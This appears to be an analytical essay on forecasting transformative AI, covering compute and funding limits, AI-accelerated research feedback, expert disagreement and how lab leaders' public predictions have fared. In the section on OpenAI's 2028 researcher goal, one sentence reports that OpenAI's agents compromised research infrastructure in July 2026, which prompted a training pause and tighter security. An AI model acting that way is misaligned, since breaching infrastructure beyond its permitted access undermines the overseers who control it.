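Past growth in the ECI depended on growth in compute, which could slow for reasons unrelated to scaling laws. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) raises the index by 6.5 points, or 15 points for each tenfold increase. If a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as tripling compute, it adds 7 points a year.

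| Yearly growth in training compute | ECI points a year | Time to gain 30 points | Time to gain 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 17 | 1.8 years | 3.5 years |
| 2.6-fold | 13 | 2.2 years | 4.5 years |
| none | 7 | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |

The middle row uses a November 2026 estimate from Epoch AI's *AI scaling* that computing capacity is growing 2.6-fold per year. A developer can increase training compute faster than that for a while by giving a larger share of its chips to one run, but not indefinitely.

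Funding also limits scaling. A training run that costs $1 billion today and triples in cost every year would cost more than $2 trillion in seven years. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors, not customers, fund most of the laboratories' spending, so a change in investors' expectations could delay a run that is technically ready. Local opposition has also become a serious obstacle. According to figures they cite from The Economist, it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

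The row with no growth in compute may be too optimistic. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many algorithmic improvements work best in large runs. In an extreme version of their model, better algorithms help only if compute grows enough to use them, so progress eventually stops if compute stops growing. Data could limit progress in a similar way if most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, as one researcher they cite argues.

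### AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems that do AI research could bring any threshold closer in time. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would make progress self-sustaining, meaning that it would accelerate even if a laboratory's staff and compute stopped growing. Suppose a model one ECI point better raises research effort by a fraction x. They estimate that 1% more effort eventually yields about 1% more algorithmic efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. Efficiency then raises the index in the same way as compute does. One extra point therefore leads to another 6.5x points, and the process sustains itself if

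6.5x > 1

or if each ECI point adds at least 15% to research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The best Claude models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so productivity rose by about 9% per point, well short of 15%. They conclude that progress is probably not self-sustaining yet, but that the feedback is getting stronger.

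Even feedback below the threshold speeds up progress. At 9%, each point eventually leads to another 0.56 points, those lead to another 0.31, and so on. If the feedback stayed equally strong, one point gained from outside the loop would grow to about 2.3 points in the long run.

The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs, so nobody can yet say with confidence whether the laboratories are above or below the threshold. If the staff's real gain was twofold, the estimate falls from 9% to 4% per point. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. At that rate, and with the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate.

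Feedback may also weaken after a strong start. AI can speed up some parts of research much more than others, and the slow parts then hold back the rest. Some improvements have a hard limit. For example, code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Experiments also need compute as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimizing code against a clear target, from the broad ones that matter for the economy. Progress could accelerate in the narrow abilities while staying slow in the broad ones.

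In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the ECI rose at twice its usual 15 points a year, it would reach a threshold 15 to 60 points away in six months to two years. But progress can double in speed once and then stop accelerating, so the doubling does not show that progress has become self-sustaining.

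### Different dates from similar evidence

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier because of METR's estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. This roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The AI commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of reaching that milestone in 2027 below 50%.

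Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel that included AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) estimated when most of its members would agree that AGI exists.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | no substantial deliberate slowdown | likely in 2027 |
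| Zvi, November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | none stated | below 50% in 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AGI | it happens before 2100 | median 2050, middle half 2039 to 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI | it happens before 2100 | median 2047 |

The experts' median of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. With that chance included, the probability of AGI reaches 50% in about 2057.

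Part of the gap comes from the definitions. The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on most useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A superhuman AI researcher could arrive years earlier. Small changes in wording can also shift forecasts by decades. Wesney (2026), in *Futures of Intelligence*, reports that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for AI that can do all tasks, but 2116 for the full automation of all occupations.

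But different definitions can't explain the whole gap between the forecasts. The AI Futures Project also forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which requires at least as much ability as the panel's AGI. According to a reader's comment on the project's blog, Kokotajlo's median forecast for this in August was November 2028, more than 20 years before the panel's. The forecasters had much the same public evidence about AI progress but disagreed about what it implied.

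*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. Forecasters can disagree even when they share a forecasting model. In a post for the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland attributes much of the remaining gap between his forecast and Kokotajlo's to "a pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents is heading.

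The same forecasters also change their minds quickly. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the group's previous model had. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Shifts of years within months may be sensible responses to new evidence, but they are a reason not to treat any one version as precise.

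Recent results support both sides. In spring 2026, the panel's experts expected the best time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but METR reported 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Planned Obsolescence's January time-horizon forecast already looked too low by early March (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues the opposite from data on real work inside OpenAI. He reports that the length of research task its AI could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied. Both results can hold if benchmarks leave out much of what makes real work difficult. In that case, it is again hard to say what score would be enough for transformative AI.

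### How much a good forecast can shift the odds

A reliable forecast of the next model still helps someone who wants a date, because it can rule out a very early arrival or make one more likely, depending on how close the threshold is. For example, a forecaster who considers every threshold within a range equally likely could give a higher probability to an early arrival after learning that the next model will gain 20 ECI points instead of 10.

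| Range of possible thresholds | Chance of crossing with a 10-point gain | Chance of crossing with a 20-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 20 points away | 33% | 100% |
| 15 to 60 points away | 0% | 11% |
| 60 to 150 points away | 0% | 0% |

The same news raises the probability by 67 percentage points, by 11, or not at all. If the threshold is far away, those 10 extra points still bring the date forward by about eight months at the usual rate. That adds about 3 percentage points to the chance of arrival by any given year within the range for someone whose probability is spread evenly over 20 years, and about 22 for someone whose probability is spread over three.

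A forecast that comes true is also evidence that the trend will last, but the evidence is often weak. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that progress will continue for a decade or level off within a few years. If the next model has a 90% chance of matching the forecast in the first case and a 60% chance in the second, a match raises the probability of continued progress from 50% to 60%. A miss would lower it to 20%. If the chance of a match were 90% in both cases, a match would not change the probability at all. A forecast of pretraining loss one generation ahead is close to that situation, because even people who expect AI progress to stall soon mostly expect the next model's loss to be close to the forecast.

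## How far ahead have lab leaders claimed to see, and how did the claims fare?

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have made public claims about AI progress from the next model to the 2030s. Their claims about the next one or two models came true. Their claims about a year ahead had mixed results. OpenAI reached one goal by its own measurements but expected AI workers too soon. The dates for the AGI claims have not arrived, so nobody has a track record of forecasting that far ahead.

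### The next model or two

Altman made the best-known short-range claim in a talk at Stanford University in spring 2024. According to the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI [Entire Talk]* (2024), he said "with a high degree of scientific certainty" that GPT-5 would be "a lot smarter than GPT 4". He added that GPT-6 "can be a lot smarter than GPT 5" and that "we are not near the top of this curve". The Decoder quoted him more strongly, as saying that GPT-6 "is going to be" a lot smarter. The transcript has several obvious mishearings, and "can be" may be another, for "gonna be".

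Altman cited no experiment and gave no date or amount. He was much more cautious about AGI. In the same talk he said he had "given up on trying to give the AGI timeline" and could imagine AI with PhD-level ability in every field having no visible effect on world economic growth for years.

Both models were much better than their predecessors. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a time horizon about 25 times GPT-4's, and GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026, scoring 17 points higher than GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second half of Altman's claim therefore held more than two years after he made it.

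GPT-5 did not fulfil Altman's prediction in the way he seemed to expect. According to a December 2024 Wall Street Journal report quoted on the web page *GPT 5*, GPT-5 was OpenAI's official name for the Orion project. The project had been running for more than 18 months, so it was already under way when Altman spoke. At least two large training runs had fallen short of researchers' hopes. OpenAI eventually released Orion as GPT-4.5 and gave the name GPT-5 to a later model. A company can hold back the next number until it has a model that fits the prediction.

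Altman had also said that the new models would be "smarter in the general sense", not just better on particular tests. That claim held up less well. According to a machine-translated report from Longport, he admitted in January 2026 that OpenAI's mistakes with the GPT-5 series had left its abilities noticeably unbalanced, and he promised a return to general-purpose models.

### About a year ahead

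In January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and make a real difference to what companies produce (quoted in 9to5Mac's *OpenAI thinks it knows how to build artificial general intelligence*). OpenAI had just announced that it was testing o3, so he was probably basing this partly on a model that already existed.

The prediction was too early, even for OpenAI's own researchers, though it was not strictly false because Altman had written "may". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that at the start of 2026 the median researcher there, ranked by use of agents, was using coding agents "only in modest amounts". By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026)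 recounts that in February 2026 Altman predicted companies would begin "hiring AI coworkers" within two years, which moved a similar milestone from 2025 to as late as early 2028.

OpenAI's next one-year claim was a goal. In October 2025 Altman and Jakub Pachocki announced that the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated researcher by March 2028. Pachocki based the prediction on continued scaling, particularly of the computing a model uses while it reasons, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. "We may totally fail at this goal," Altman said, as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

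On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The evidence it published is substantial:

- Agents did 3.1 workdays of activity for every workday of human labor in the research organization.
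- Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although they also had much more compute.
- From January to July, agents' success rates generally rose on tasks of several lengths.
- In the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

The first two figures measure activity. An agent that spends all day on a dead end adds as much to the count of workdays as one that finds something useful. The success rates are closer to what matters, but OpenAI used an AI agent to judge success and left out uncertain cases. If 50 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 20 clearly failed and 30 were uncertain, the published success rate would be 71%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%.

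The definition also makes the goal easier to reach than the word "intern" suggests. Few people would expect a laboratory to speed up much by hiring more human interns who needed help with most half-day tasks. The Decoder's account of the original announcement described a system that would significantly accelerate research. OpenAI thinks its tools do that, but says the overall pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as its usage figures. The evidence it published makes its claim to have met the goal plausible, but outsiders can't confirm the claim without the tasks and transcripts.

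### OpenAI's researcher by March 2028

The second goal is 18 months further off than the first and much harder. The Decoder described it as a fully autonomous researcher able to run its own projects, while OpenAI's September 2026 post describes an automated researcher "that can work under human supervision". The difference may be only in The Decoder's wording, but a system that still needs regular help in 2028 would meet only the second description. Altman, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, said he would rather set this goal and "define what that means" than look for a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone. That is better than using an undefined term, as long as OpenAI publishes the test before it announces the result.

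OpenAI reports "strong progress", but in August 2026 high-level planning was still a minimal share of what its agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities. The remaining tasks are those current models are worst at. Altman has said that language models "seem much worse than people" on very long tasks that require good judgment.

Safety decisions, which scaling curves cannot predict, could also change the date. After its agents compromised research infrastructure in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It tightened security again on 7 August, and over the next week the share of its reinforcement-learning chips used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, though other models took up most of the freed capacity.

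### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Anthropic has made the most ambitious claim with a date. It defines powerful AI as a system that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can use every interface available to someone working at a computer, can work on its own for hours, days or weeks, and can control laboratory equipment and robots. In a submission to the White House dated 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On its website, Anthropic summarized the submission more firmly, writing that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In the submission's introduction, it wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

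If powerful AI arrived in 2028, the first of these versions would hold because it gives only an earliest date, the second would be wrong and the third would be right. The website credits its version to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei summarized that essay in much weaker terms in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), writing that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", but could also be "considerably further out".

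The submission based its date on "current research trajectories", and the website also cited Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code as evidence. In his January essay, Amodei cited METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take humans about four hours, with a 50% success rate. He also described the scaling laws as the observation that AI gets predictably better at nearly every measurable cognitive skill as developers add compute and training tasks. This claim is much broader than a curve fitted to loss. Lockwood calls it a reinterpretation of scaling laws, like the successive reinterpretations that kept Moore's Law in use after its original meaning stopped holding.

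The earliest date in these claims has only just arrived, and no company has publicly shown a system that meets all four conditions. Amodei added in his essay that AI might be one to two years from building its next generation autonomously, which would mean between early 2027 and early 2028. In a later interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the host summarized his estimate for powerful AI as "just a few years".

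One projection in the submission is easier to check. Anthropic expected that by 2027, training a single leading model would take clusters drawing about five gigawatts. If each H100 chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, five gigawatts would power 3.6 million chips. Running at 40% of full speed for 100 days, those chips would perform about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP, or 600 times GPT-4's training compute. That is 1.4 generations beyond GPT-4, not much further than published loss forecasts have reached. But a loss forecast can't show whether the model would match a Nobel Prize winner.

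### Altman on AGI

In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was possible "in a few thousand days (!)", as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*. Two thousand days from then is March 2030, three thousand is December 2032 and five thousand is June 2038. He claimed only that it was possible, so a later arrival would not prove him wrong.

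In his January 2025 post, Altman claimed that OpenAI was confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He gave no date, and only building AGI could test the claim. Fortune (2025) noted that he was lowering expectations that same month, after some enthusiasts had taken hints from OpenAI employees as a sign that AGI already existed.

On 14 February 2026, Sam Altman told TreeHacks, a student programming event at Stanford, that he would bet there was "another new architecture to find". He expected it to improve on transformers, the design behind today's language models, as much as transformers had improved on LSTMs, the older design they replaced. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that scaling alone will not produce AGI, called this a significant retreat from Altman's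 2025 claim.

The rest of the talk doesn't support that reading. A reader who watched the recording posted time-stamped notes under Marcus's article. According to the notes, Altman was asked which area of AI was as undervalued as OpenAI had been in 2016. He answered with advice about where to look for a breakthrough and added that models were finally smart enough to help with the search. The Stanford Daily reports that he also told second-year students at the talk that they would "graduate into a world with AGI in it", which puts AGI no later than about June 2028. He did not say that AGI required the new architecture. Marcus is right that Altman did not claim to have found one, and the remark implies that he thinks a large improvement over transformers is still available.

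Altman later defended scaling large language models (LLMs) at another Stanford event, as The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* reports. "Betting against LLMs scaling at this point feels quite misguided to me," he said, citing an OpenAI model's recent disproof of a mathematical conjecture. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in a 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He said the company had "definitively answered" how far text models can go: "it is going to go to AGI". He also said OpenAI had "line of sight" to much better models that year. He could have based the claim about that year on models in training, but establishing that text models will reach AGI would take far more evidence.

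### What the claims rest on

| Claim | Made | Expected date | Main basis | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-6 much smarter | spring 2024 | none | scaling and work in progress | true |
| AI agents change companies' output | January 2025 | 2025 | models in testing | too early |
| Research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | a plan and continued scaling | met, by OpenAI's measurements |
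| Powerful AI | March 2025 | late 2026 or 2027 at the earliest | past trends and current models | not yet due |
| Automated researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | a plan and continued scaling | not yet due |
| AGI | February 2026 | about June 2028 | past progress | not yet due |

None of the speakers published a scaling experiment with their claim. The first claim comes closest to what such experiments can support, and only the direction of change had to be right. Goals also differ from forecasts, because a company can move staff and chips towards a goal and then decide whether it has reached it. Success with the intern is good evidence that OpenAI can plan a year of research, but weaker evidence that it can predict when a much larger problem will be solved.

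Lab leaders have strong commercial reasons to predict rapid progress publicly. When Altman announced the 2028 goal, OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on infrastructure. Anthropic's submission used the prospect of powerful AI to argue for tighter export controls, wider government use of AI and 50 gigawatts of new power. Even warnings can help a company look important. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei's January essay said powerful AI might be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century. None of this shows that the leaders are insincere, and OpenAI and Anthropic may have sought money and electricity because they believed their forecasts.

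Supporters and critics both remember the record selectively. Supporters remember that GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4 but forget that Orion was supposed to be GPT-5. On the critics' side, Futurism wrote when GPT-5 came out that it seemed to confirm, at least to some degree, suspicions that AI was approaching a plateau, but the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about as fast as before for the next 13 months. Altman told the Stanford students in 2024 that someone who predicts 17 recessions when only two happen deserves little credit for getting those two right.

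### Should outsiders defer to insiders?

Insiders see what outsiders can't, including unreleased models, losses from runs still in progress, failed experiments and orders for chips that will arrive in two years. OpenAI's leaders bet on scaling when, by Altman's account, many researchers thought AGI was a century away, and they have been right about scaling for longer than most of their critics. They have also sometimes predicted a specific month, which is easier to prove wrong than a claim like "scaling will hit a wall". An outsider who ignored them in 2024 would have been more surprised by GPT-5 and GPT-6 than one who listened.

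But insiders have less of an advantage the further ahead they forecast. In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had no complete internal system significantly more advanced than what it had released. If so, his private information covered only months of progress, and a forecast for 2028 had to rest mostly on trends that anyone could extend. Insiders also know their own plans, which helps them predict compute but not how good an AI has to be before it can do research alone.

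Agreement among insiders is hard to interpret too. Altman said in 2024 that people who join OpenAI doubting that AGI will be so important tend to believe it after about three months. Outsiders can't tell whether these people saw convincing evidence or adopted their colleagues' views. Leaders of different companies also change their views around the same time. Between autumn 2024 and January 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind went from saying AGI could come in "as soon as 10 years" to saying it was "probably three to five years" away, while Altman and Amodei were also growing more confident. All three had seen the first reasoning models, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

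Statements that go against a speaker's interest deserve more weight. Suppose an outsider gives AGI by 2028 a 30% chance, and thinks a lab leader would predict it 90% of the time if it was that close and 70% of the time if it was not. Hearing the prediction should raise the outsider's estimate only to about 36%, while hearing the leader say AGI would take longer should lower it to about 13%. OpenAI has described its progress towards 2028 as strong, but has also admitted that its agents needed help with over half of their successful half-day tasks. By this reasoning, outsiders can learn more from the admission.
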